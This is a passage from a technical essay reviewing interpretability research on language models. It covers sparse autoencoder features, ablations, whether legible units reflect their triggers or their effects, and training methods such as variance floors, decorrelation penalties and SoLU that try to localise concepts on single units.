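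The test also records only the score for the feature's token as the *next* token, which is narrower than measuring whether the model needs the feature. If a feature fires on "Manhattan", the test shows whether the model becomes less likely to predict a second "Manhattan", but not whether it gets worse at predicting "skyline". Most of the word detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT lowered the score of the current word, so a detector's effect on that score can be a poor guide to its usefulness.

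In late layers, the result may partly follow from how the researchers chose the features. The Gemma models use the same vector, the token's embedding, to represent a token on input and to score it as a prediction. A feature whose output points along this vector directly raises the token's score, so removing the feature should lower it. The effect did grow with depth. As a check, Cho and colleagues removed other features whose output directions were as close to the token's embedding as they could find, though close matches were scarce. The single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine cases, but in one layer of Llama the comparison features' effect was 69% as large.

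### Different dictionaries for one model

How much a feature matters also depends on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's score by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with another.

The number of features that can be active at once has a similar effect. In SAEs for layer 1 of the same model, removing a single-token feature lowered the score by an average of 0.152 when 25 features could be active, but by 0.036 when 100 could. With fewer active features, each accounts for more of the activations and removing one takes more away, so the result of an ablation depends on the dictionary as well as the feature.

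Cho and colleagues also compared families of SAEs. After they removed a feature from the Llama-based models, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value 96 to 98% of the time, which suggests that other features carried the same information. For most of the Gemma SAEs, it stayed within that range 62 to 71% of the time. But the SAE families were used on different models, so the difference could come from the models rather than the SAEs.

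Automatically generated explanations contained the top token for 64% of single-token features in GPT-2 but for 8% of the others. Many single-token features therefore get the label we would expect. The lower figure for the other features doesn't mean their labels are bad, because a good description of a broader feature need not name any particular word. For example, "legal terms" could accurately describe a feature whose top token is "plaintiff".

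### Do SAEs favour surface features?

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that SAEs favour surface features, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence. They blame the training method, which treats each token independently of its neighbours.

The sparsity penalty could produce this preference. Suppose a model represents "French text" and "the word *table*" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 2α. A single feature for "*table* in French text", pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41α. If the dictionary has room for a feature for each common French word, the penalty is lower with those features than with a general French feature. The model may still have a direction for French, even if the dictionary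 doesn't include it.

Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and train them to stay similar from one token to the next. They add this term to the loss, along with a matching one that swaps the roles of the two tokens:

−log [exp(*s*(**z**ₜ, **z**ₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(**z**ₜ, **z**ʲₜ₋₁))]

Here **z**ₜ lists the strengths of the high-level features at token *t*, *s* is cosine similarity, and *j* runs over all the passages in a batch, including the current one. With ten passages, the term is 2.30 if the high-level features are the same everywhere. It falls to 1.46 if they are constant within each passage and have nothing in common between passages. The term doesn't constrain the remaining features, which reconstruct whatever the high-level ones miss.

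In tests on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, probes on the new features identified an exam question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better than probes on ordinary SAE features. Both kinds of probe were about equally good at identifying parts of speech, and the new method's reconstruction was almost as accurate as an ordinary SAE's. This supports the view that SAEs can miss abstract information that the model contains.

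The choice of objective strongly affected what the dictionary represented. In Pythia, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour raised accuracy on the source question by 0.11 but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10. The improvement isn't surprising, since the loss directly rewards features that distinguish passages. The evidence for a question's subject could also be a tally of characteristic words, like the evidence for French.

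Bhalla and colleagues treat information that lasts as high-level and information that changes quickly as low-level, but how long information lasts doesn't determine how abstract it is. A clause boundary, for example, depends on how several tokens relate but occurs at only one of them, so training for consistency would keep it out of the high-level features. The method may therefore help with topics and languages, but not with clause boundaries, the concept at the centre of Oskin's comparison.

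### Dividing the weights instead

Another approach is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ Σ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, **v**ᵢ, and writes another, **u**ᵢ, like a neuron without a nonlinearity. A second network learns which pieces matter at each token. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the pieces that don't matter there is partly or completely removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. The method is therefore tied more closely than the SAE objective to what the model computes.

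The model used about 10,000 pieces in total, and about 205 at a typical token. Unlike an SAE, the method didn't divide concepts more finely when more pieces were available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available increased eightfold. A narrow piece for "*table* in French text" would fail the removal test, because leaving it switched on alongside similar pieces would distort the output.

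The decomposition is still imperfect. Keeping only the pieces marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input along **v**ᵢ was positive or negative, similar to the toy network in which two features shared one number.

Many of the pieces the researchers describe are labeled as responding to surface features of text. In the second attention layer, one responds to newlines and the ends of texts, another to punctuation, spaces and brackets, and another to the word "it". Others respond to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, or to the openings of scientific papers. The researchers picked these as examples, so we can't infer what share of all the pieces detects surface features.

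A piece that responds mainly to a short list of words can also help the model detect a relation between tokens. The piece for "it" contributes to attention keys and the piece for verbs like "is" contributes to queries, so together they detect a verb that follows "it", as in "it is raining".

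## Does legibility reflect what a unit responds to or what it does?

The piece of a weight matrix that responds to "it" is easy to label, but the label leaves out its function, which is to help the model detect a verb that follows. People may often call a unit legible because the tokens that trigger it look alike, regardless of what the unit does. The division between legible surface detectors and illegible abstract ones would then partly reflect how researchers look at units.

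There are two other explanations. Networks may really represent surface features in single units and spread other features over many. Or the illegible units may be as specific as the legible ones but respond to things people have no words for.

All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different results. If units are legible because the inputs that trigger them look alike, they should be easy to describe even when they do nothing useful. If networks represent surface features in single units, those units should detect the features in tests that don't rely on anyone's impression of a unit. If we lack the vocabulary for abstract units, they should be hard to describe even when we examine their outputs as well as their triggers.

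Some direct evidence supports localisation. A search of OPT found thousands of word detectors by counting which tokens activated each neuron, so the result didn't depend on anyone finding the neurons legible. But this kind of test needs a category that a simple rule can label, and digits are much easier to label than clause boundaries.

### Detecting and naming

Oskin measures detecting and naming separately. He counts an operand as detecting cleanly if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance across contexts is at least 0.003. An operand that is fully on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest passes, with a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, while one that is always on fails because it has no variance. By this standard, 78% of the feed-forward operands in the July model detect cleanly.

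The standard doesn't require the triggering tokens to have anything in common, so an operand that switched on for an arbitrary tenth of the vocabulary would also pass. The figure is also fragile, because many operands have a variance just above the threshold. Oskin warns that it can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints.

To test whether each unit's output could be named, he projected it onto the vocabulary and checked whether the promoted tokens belonged to a recognisable category. With the logit lens, 7,131 of 18,432 units (38.7%) passed. When he also allowed a corrected version, the tuned lens, 65.3% passed, and in one layer the share rose from 15% to 73%. He reports that the units with nameable outputs are a subset of those that detect something cleanly. If this also holds with the tuned lens, only about 13% of units detect something cleanly but have no nameable output.

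It may be possible to name even these units. The list of categories seems to have had only seven entries, so a unit that promoted legal terms could fail just because law wasn't on the list. In the final layer, only about 10% of units passed, although vectors there are closest to the model's vocabulary. Oskin thinks these units make fine adjustments to the scores of many tokens. If so, they would be hard to name but not necessarily abstract.

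He also suggests that some units compute combinations, such as "*A* and not *B*", that the model formed to make its predictions but that match no human concept. This is plausible. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that fires on passive verbs, on neighbouring prepositions, and on past participles in one type of clause. English has no word for this set, but a sentence can describe it, so a unit can be legible even when what it detects has no name.

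### "It was the best of times"

Some abstract operations do have names. Oskin gave the model the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completed with "worst". The logit lens showed nothing related to this answer before layer 9, but with the tuned lens he found a feed-forward unit in layer 3 that promotes "worst" and one in layer 5 that writes "opposite". At the positions of "best of times", an attention head in layer 5 wrote "ever", "imaginable" and "possible", words that often follow a superlative.

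"Opposite" describes how the next word relates to "best", but would itself be an odd next word here. The unit therefore seems to represent an operation rather than an answer, and the model's vocabulary has a token for that operation. This counts against the idea that abstract units are illegible because no word exists for them.

This result is weaker evidence that the model computes an antonym, because the sentence opens *A Tale of Two Cities* and the model may have memorised it. Oskin also chose, for each layer, the position where the output was most relevant to the task. A search over many layers, positions and top tokens will sometimes produce a fitting word by chance. The top tokens besides "opposite" were a line break, "exact", "last" and "after". A better test would ablate the unit on less famous pairs of opposites and check whether the model still completed them.

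### Nameable units were not better places to edit

Oskin tested whether units with nameable outputs are good places to change a model's behaviour. He added a multiple of a token's embedding to the vector that a unit writes, so that the unit promotes that token whenever it fires. He adjusted the multiple until the edits were equally effective, then measured how much the model's predictions changed at positions where the unit wasn't firing. Units that switched on and off most cleanly caused the least disturbance there, with a rank correlation of −0.56 across 294 units. Nameable units caused more disturbance than others, with a correlation of 0.48, so a nameable output may be poor evidence of what a unit does.

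The result for clean switching follows almost automatically from the edit's design, because the edit's effect is proportional to the unit's activation and is therefore zero wherever the activation is zero. Depth may explain the result for names, because edits to deep units stayed the most local and few units in the last layer were nameable. The edit also works by adding a new output, so there is little reason to expect the legibility of the old output to help. The experiment shows that a name is a poor guide to where to edit, but named units may still have a function.

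### Full stops in, capital letters out

A unit's trigger and its effect can differ even when both are easy to describe. The sentence-final neurons in Pythia, for example, fire on punctuation but make most capitalised tokens more likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that they also lower the scores of most lower-case tokens. Among capitalised tokens, words like "Finally" and "However" rose most, while proper nouns, chemical elements and mixed-case names from computer code fell most.

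"Full-stop neuron" and "neuron for words that open a sentence" therefore describe the same unit. Someone sorting units by what triggers them would class it as a surface feature, but someone sorting by effect might call it a sentence-boundary neuron, which sounds much closer to the abstract operator that Oskin found spread over 21 units.

Sometimes a unit is clear only when what it responds to is combined with what it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about competition in business and finance, and promotes the concept of war. Together, the two suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

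They compared descriptions based on three kinds of evidence: the text that most activates a feature, the tokens that its output vector promotes, and the tokens whose scores change most when researchers amplify the feature. Each description faced two tests:

- **Input:** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
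- **Output:** The researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. The description passed if a second model could use it to pick out the right text.

An uninformative description would pass the input test about half the time and the output test about a third of the time. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating text passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two kinds based on outputs. Both output-based kinds did better on the output test. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, descriptions based on activating text passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the output-based kinds. Knowing what activates a feature therefore helps predict its effect, but less than direct evidence of that effect does. Descriptions that combined all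 three kinds of evidence generally did best.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes two features whose output vectors each decode to an obvious word. One is strongly active on "primary", but amplifying it didn't make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model just repeated "school", as if completing "primary school". This feature's effect is to predict what follows the word, much as the "school" detector in OPT promotes "district". The other feature decodes to "hair" and steered the model well, even though it scored zero on the test of what activates it.

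This mismatch also appears in comparisons of whole SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.30 between how interpretable an SAE's features are and how well they steer. If we picked two SAEs at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour is not the best way to steer that behaviour.

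### Why triggers look so orderly

Most descriptions of a unit start from the text that activates it most strongly. This text can show a clear pattern even when the unit has no single meaning, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model from Google. The Quora questions that most activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia passages that most activated it were about events and began with a date, and the passages from novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

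The researchers then gave two annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a unit, in 82% of the sets of sentences farthest along a random direction, and in 14% of the sets chosen at random. On average, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Their explanation is partly geometric. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be alike. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so what those sentences have in common changes from one collection to the next. These units are coordinates of a layer's output, whose axes are largely arbitrary, so random directions unsurprisingly did just as well. But feed-forward neurons can mislead in the same way, as happened with the one that seemed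 to detect German word fragments.

A somewhat safer method is to compute a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports, most turned out to respond to the sport in general, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

Automated methods usually produce one description per unit, which favours units whose triggers look alike. For example, most explanations of the single-token features in GPT-2 contained the right word. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues instead sort the examples that activate each unit most strongly into five clusters and describe each cluster. They found that a neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic" responds to several very different concepts.

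To score a description, they generated ten texts that fit it and measured how well the unit's activation separated these from 1,000 other texts. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for a single description from an older method. Even if all five descriptions were useless, the best would average about 0.61 by chance, because an AUC based on only ten positive texts is noisy. The improvement for these neurons therefore looks real, but SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 scored 0.57 and 0.54, no better than this chance level.

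In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to make descriptions more precise by replacing free English with a small pattern language. Its patterns combine exact strings, forms of a word, categories such as colours, and contexts. A pattern for colour words in political contexts, for example, matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". These patterns were about as accurate as English descriptions and more consistent. Given different samples of text for the same feature, the method produced identical patterns 34% of the time, while two methods that used English produced identical descriptions 12% and 0% of the time. In a study, 24 AI experts predicted what would activate a feature at least as well from the patterns as from English descriptions for 9 of 12 features.

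But every building block in the language describes text that activates a feature. The language can express "a full stop" but not "makes a capital letter more likely", so it can make a feature's triggers more legible without describing its effects.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) contains a hint that triggers and outputs can be almost unrelated. The researchers labelled 2,048 features from GPT-2 Small by whether the tokens around their activations were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture, then grouped the features in several ways. When they grouped features by lists of those tokens, 85% belonged to the most common type in their group. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because the labels came from the same lists. When they grouped features by the vectors that the features write, the figure was 75%. Symbols seem to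 have been the most common type in all of these groups. If so, 75% is just the share of all features labelled as symbols, and the grouping revealed nothing about the type of token. The text was artificial and full of punctuation, so the result may not hold for ordinary writing.

### Legible features in untrained networks

If a feature is legible whenever its triggers look alike, even a network that has learned nothing should have legible features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised all the weights in some versions and kept the trained token embeddings in another. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise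 in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE, based on text that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUC for this task was similar for trained and random weights at every layer tested, while the control stayed near 0.5.

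The control suggests that this happens because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, which an SAE can find. The control removes this consistency. Multiplying by a random matrix also preserves the structure. If a vector is a sum of a few features, **x** = Σ *zᵢ***dᵢ**, then *W***x** = Σ *zᵢ*(*W***dᵢ**), which is a sum of the same few features in new directions. Heap and colleagues consider this explanation and the possibility that random networks make representations sparser, but they don't determine the cause.

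This is the best evidence that triggers alone can make features legible, since these networks were never trained to use the features. But random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. Networks with similar average scores can also have different kinds of features, and the random networks' features responded to fewer distinct tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that a network learned its features, not that the features of trained models are meaningless.

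The same comparison would be useful for single units. If each token gave each of the 1,536 units in an untrained layer an independent random value from a bell curve, the most extreme unit for any one token, such as a newline, would typically be more than three standard deviations from its average. Very few other tokens would reach that value, so this unit would detect newlines with an AUC above 0.998. The best unit would have an AUC of about 0.79 for a category of ten equally common tokens, and about 0.53 for a thousand.

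Oskin's scores were 1.00 for newlines, 0.97 for digits and 0.75 for capitalised words. The perfect newline score may therefore have little to do with training, at least in an early layer where context adds little noise. The digit and capital scores are well above what this calculation gives, which is better evidence that training grouped those tokens together. The localisation explanation seems to hold for digits, but the newline unit is the least informative about what the network learned.

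### Can interventions settle what a unit does?

Researchers can test a unit's function directly, rather than infer it from the unit's description, by ablating or amplifying the unit and measuring what changes. Some legible units clearly pass this test, such as the German neuron in Pythia and the plural unit in the LSTM. Others may fail it. Even a direction that one unit reproduces perfectly can have almost no effect, as was the case for the loudest direction in Oskin's deep layers.

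Interventions are the right kind of evidence, but they don't show that we have divided the network into the right parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions kept partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

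These directions may be less random than they sound, because a restricted feature can still learn a great deal. Suppose **r** is a random starting direction and **f** is a useful one at right angles to it. The vector 0.8**r** + 0.6**f** satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 with **f**, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, editing along a direction that only partly matches a concept can work as well as editing along a fully trained one. A successful edit shows that a direction affects the concept, but not that the model uses that direction as a unit.

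Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs captured about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. If surface features tend to be more common than abstract ones, SAEs will overrepresent them, and the legible part of a network will make the whole network look more superficial than it is.

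A different objection is that we may be unable to state a unit's function without referring to the rest of the network. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. It gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a loop. The variable is essential to the program, but it may correspond to nothing in the input or output. Neither kind of description would then identify it, and we would have to understand the loop first.

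The essay also describes features in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. Many of these features seemed to have a narrower meaning in the text that activated them most. Ablating such a feature on one kind of sentence would show what it does there, but it may do something different elsewhere. It is therefore safer to describe a unit's function on a particular task than to assign it one function everywhere.

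### How many tokens does a feature depend on?

To find out whether legibility follows triggers, we need a measure of how superficial a trigger is that doesn't depend on how easily people can describe it. Heap and colleagues used the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log₂ *pₜ*

Here *pₜ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, measured on its most activating examples. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. The average entropy rose with depth in trained models, while in random ones it stayed lower and didn't show this rise. Boggust and colleagues found a similar trend using their pattern language, where features from deeper layers needed longer patterns with more general categories.

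Neither measure shows whether a feature depends on context. A detector for capital letters needs only the current token, but if it were equally active on 1,000 words, its entropy would be about 10 bits. A feature that fired only on commas between clauses would have zero entropy, even though detecting those commas requires the surrounding words. The noise control also had consistently high entropy, although its features were not abstract. Long patterns are ambiguous too, because a feature that responds to several unrelated things also needs a long description.

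We could instead measure how much of a feature's variance remains once we know the current token:

context share = E[Var(*a* | current token)] / Var(*a*)

The context share is zero for the capitals detector. If commas make up 4% of the text, and the clause feature has an activation of 1 on half of them and 0 on everything else, its total variance is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. Knowing the token leaves a variance of 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01, so the context share is about 51%. This measure correctly ranks the clause feature above the capitals detector.

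We could find how far back a feature depends on context by replacing everything before the last few tokens, then keeping more tokens until the replacement no longer changes the activation. Correlations would be less reliable, because a feature that responded only to the word "le" would still correlate with the French words that tend to occur near it.

However, a neuron can depend on many tokens without representing anything abstract. For example, one that adds up weak clues that a text is French may depend on dozens of tokens but represent no grammar. Reordering the words in a sentence can help distinguish a neuron that tallies words from one that represents grammar. "The boys near the car" and "The car near the boys" contain the same words, so a simple tally would be the same at the end of both, but a unit that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural should give different values.

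With such a measure, we could compare units that respond to a single token with units that depend on more context, choosing units that have equally large effects when ablated. If people described the effects of both groups equally well but the triggers of the single-token group much better, that would be good evidence that legibility comes from the trigger.

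## Can training put an abstract concept on a single unit?

Oskin built a single unit that detects a combination of concepts from different parts of a text. To find a direction for "king", he averaged the residual stream in layer 6 of the July model over contexts that contained the concept, and subtracted the average over contexts that didn't. He did the same for "France", then set the weights of the unit's operands to these two directions. On held-out text, the unit's AND product reached 0.35 when both concepts were present and stayed at zero when only one was.

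A ReLU neuron can detect a pair of yes-or-no inputs, as in the earlier example of a layer that checks every pair. Oskin argues that an ordinary neuron can't detect a pair of concepts, because it computes only one weighted sum. But a ReLU neuron would make mistakes mainly when one concept was unusually strong, so the advantage of his units is smaller than he suggests.

It is less clear whether training would produce such a unit on its own. If abstract concepts are inherently spread over many units, changing the architecture or the training shouldn't put them on single units.

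The training task affects how much logic each unit performs. In June, Oskin trained small networks of AND and AND NOT units to decide whether a list of seven to nine bits contained an odd number of ones, which depends on every bit. Over 15 runs, the share of units that actually used both operands jumped from under 1% to about 48% when the network learned the task. In a language model with the same kind of unit, the average AND product in layer 0 fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the text. That average could also fall because units fired less often, but the contrast suggests that predicting text does little to train units to combine two conditions.

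### Why pushing units towards 0 or 1 can kill them

Oskin's penalty for indecisive units is the average of *v*(1 − *v*) over tokens, where *v* is an operand's value. Write E for an average over tokens and μ for the mean of *v*. The variance is E[*v*²] − μ², so

E[*v*(1 − *v*)] = μ − E[*v*²] = μ(1 − μ) − Var(*v*)

A unit that is fully on for 10% of tokens and off for the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. A unit that is always off has a mean and variance of zero, so its penalty is also zero. The penalty is therefore the same for a working detector and a dead one.

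For a given mean, a larger variance makes the penalty smaller, so the formula doesn't quite support Oskin's description of it as a variance-minimiser in disguise. The danger is that the penalty pushes each value above 0.5 up and each value below 0.5 down. Suppose that early in training a unit is at 0.4 on digits and 0.1 on everything else. The penalty pushes both values towards 0, and unless the prediction loss pushes harder the other way, the unit ends up off on every token. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so the unit receives almost no gradient and rarely recovers.

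When Oskin applied the penalty to every operand, only 2% of the feed-forward operands ended up as clean detectors, and most of the others were constant. Perplexity on the LAMBADA test rose to 240, compared with 153 when he left the feed-forward operands alone. He repaired the damage with a variance floor, which adds this term to the loss for each operand:

max(0, 1 − Var(*v*)/0.003)

The variance-floor term is 1 for a constant operand and 0 once the operand's variance reaches 0.003. With this term applied from the first training step, 25% of feed-forward operands became clean detectors and perplexity fell to 144. Letting each unit learn its own mixture of logic and GELU, with a penalty for using GELU, raised the share of clean detectors to 78%.

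The variance floor keeps units responsive without determining what they respond to, but it favours common concepts. A unit that is either fully on or fully off has a variance of μ(1 − μ), so it must be on for at least 0.3% of tokens to avoid the penalty. Most individual words are rarer than that. Clause boundaries are common enough to meet the threshold, so the floor can't explain why Oskin found them spread over 21 units.

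Attention can collapse in a similar way. Oskin tried to make attention heads easier to interpret by tying their outputs to the vocabulary, but the heads ended up producing constant outputs that matched each word's frequency. Leaving the outputs free and bounding only the values that attention moves prevented this.

### A penalty on units that fire together

A unit can be a clean detector and still be one of hundreds of copies. Oskin therefore trained more versions of the July model with a penalty on the correlation *R* between operands in the same layer:

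λ × average of *Rᵢⱼ*² over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A pair that always fires together contributes 1 to the average, and an unrelated pair contributes nothing. The strongest penalty changed the network a great deal:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the correlation between operands | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Later units that read each concept | 21 | 1.4 |
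| Inputs needed to reconstruct what a unit reads | 2 | 15 |
| Operands that detect cleanly | 78% | 62% |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA | 0.232 | 0.239 |

Perplexity on held-out text also stayed flat. Without the penalty, changing a concept required editing a median of 562 units that fired together, and stronger edits increasingly disturbed predictions where the concept was absent. With the strongest penalty, editing one unit was enough, and the disturbance was roughly a hundred times smaller and didn't grow with the strength of the edit.

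Oskin describes this as a concept moving from 562 units to one, but also writes that the penalty did not make abstract concepts compact and even spread them more widely. These statements can both be true because he uses "concept" in two ways. The 562 units are near copies of one another, and the penalty removes copies. The abstract concepts he found in the deep layers are patterns that no single unit reproduces. The penalty may not affect such a pattern, since it is zero when the pattern's units vary independently.

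The drop from 562 units to one was also nearly guaranteed, since the penalty trains units not to fire together and the count includes only units that do. The predictions got no worse, which is more informative because it suggests that the model didn't need the copies. Oskin cautions that reusing concepts may help a model handle unfamiliar combinations, which his tests didn't measure. He doesn't report repeating the rank experiment on the decorrelated model, so we don't know how many directions its deep layers need.

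The penalty concentrated some predictions in fewer components. After "The cat is much bigger", the effective number of components promoting "than" fell from about 31 to 15, compared with about 1,200 in an ordinary model of the same size. Two of the largest contributors were feed-forward units that fire on comparatives such as "longer" and "less". But for other predictions, such as "be" after "They will never", the contributions were spread over hundreds of components.

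### Units with a memory

The memory units in Oskin's June models are the strongest counterexample to the idea that relations between tokens must be distributed. Like the LSTM cells that tracked quotation marks, they carry information forward from one token to the next. Each has a detector *M* for the current token and keeps two records of it. One is the fading maximum *E* described earlier, and the other is a running average:

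*P*ₜ = (1 − λ)*M*ₜ + λ*P*ₜ₋₁

Here λ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. The layer writes both records to the residual stream. At the start of training, a record took about 69 tokens to halve. By the end, 88.5% of the fading maxima halved within two tokens, and the most persistent one took about 18 tokens.

In layer 9, Oskin found four detectors of grammatical licensing, in which one word makes another likely later in the sentence. All four appeared in both versions of the model that had learned to forget:

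| The unit responds to | It promotes | Example | Value of *M* on the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | than | "rather than" | 0.95 |
| Passive participles | by | "made by" | 0.72 |
| Verbs of motion or change | into | "turning them into" | 0.84 |
| "Neither" and "either" | nor, or | "neither quick nor" | 0.57 |

Some of these examples don't need the memory. The model predicts "than" while it is still at "rather", so a unit without memory could promote it. In "neither quick nor", the model predicts "nor" one token after "neither". With a typical half-life of 1.5 tokens, the record has fallen from 0.57 to about 0.36 by then, which is still usable. After ten tokens, only about 1% would remain. These units can therefore bridge a gap of a word or two, but attention would have to connect "more" with a "than" at the end of a long phrase.

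The loss in accuracy was small at first. On BLiMP, a test in which a model chooses the grammatical sentence from a pair, the best version with memory scored 81.0% after one pass through the text. An ordinary model scored 80.7%, and a model with AND units but no memory scored 78.8%. After a second pass, the ordinary model improved to 82.3%, while the best version with memory stayed at 81.0%. These figures come from one training run per design.

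Oskin hasn't yet checked whether the gain over the model without memory came from sentences that involve licensing, and he doesn't report ablating the four detectors. So we know what the detectors respond to and which words they promote, but not how much the model depends on them. Oskin estimates that only about 2% of the model's parameters belonged to components that people could name. The memory added some interpretable units, but concepts still shared units elsewhere in the model.

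### Making it costly to spread

An older approach weakens any signal that is spread over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity with

SoLU(**x**)ᵢ = *xᵢ* × exp(*xᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*xⱼ*)

The fraction of its activation that a neuron keeps is close to 1 if the activation is much larger than the rest, and small for the other neurons. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long. Concepts on single neurons therefore pass through almost unchanged, while those spread over many neurons shrink.

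Used alone, this made the models perform only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size. Evaluators then spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the text that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. In models with up to 40 layers, they found a clear pattern for about 60% of neurons, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

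Some of the legible neurons seemed fairly abstract, in that they responded to context as well as to the token. One fired on numbers only when they counted people, and others each fired on the word "die" in only one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans).

But the normalisation step can undo the suppression by scaling a distributed concept's small values back up when no single neuron dominates. To check for this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that concepts still shared neurons, and that the design partly hid this in weak activations that evaluators weren't looking at. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations,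 for the same reason.

The drop in performance without normalisation also suggests that sharing neurons is not only an accident of training. If it were, discouraging it shouldn't have reduced performance so much.

### One neuron per feature in a toy model

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, removed sharing more completely, in a much simpler setting. Their networks had to recover 512 features, about eight of them present at a time, from 64 numbers that mixed them together. The hidden layer had 1,024 neurons, two for each feature.

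Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but differed in whether they localised features on single neurons or shared them among many. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one dedicated neuron, and five more had two.

The dedicated neurons had negative biases, so weak interference from other features didn't activate them. Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training by starting every bias near −1. No neuron fired at that value, so the network couldn't learn until a small decay term had slowly brought the biases close enough to zero for neurons to fire. Networks that started this way ended up with mostly single-feature neurons at every learning rate tested.

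This didn't increase the loss, but it required more neurons than features, and so more computation. About 64 neurons still responded to most features, and their main function was to adjust how confident the network was in its output.

These features were designed to be independent of one another, so none was abstract in the way a clause boundary is. A language model also distinguishes far more features than it has neurons. The researchers' simple attempts to reduce the computation extra neurons need by removing connections made the loss much worse.

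### Networks with almost no connections

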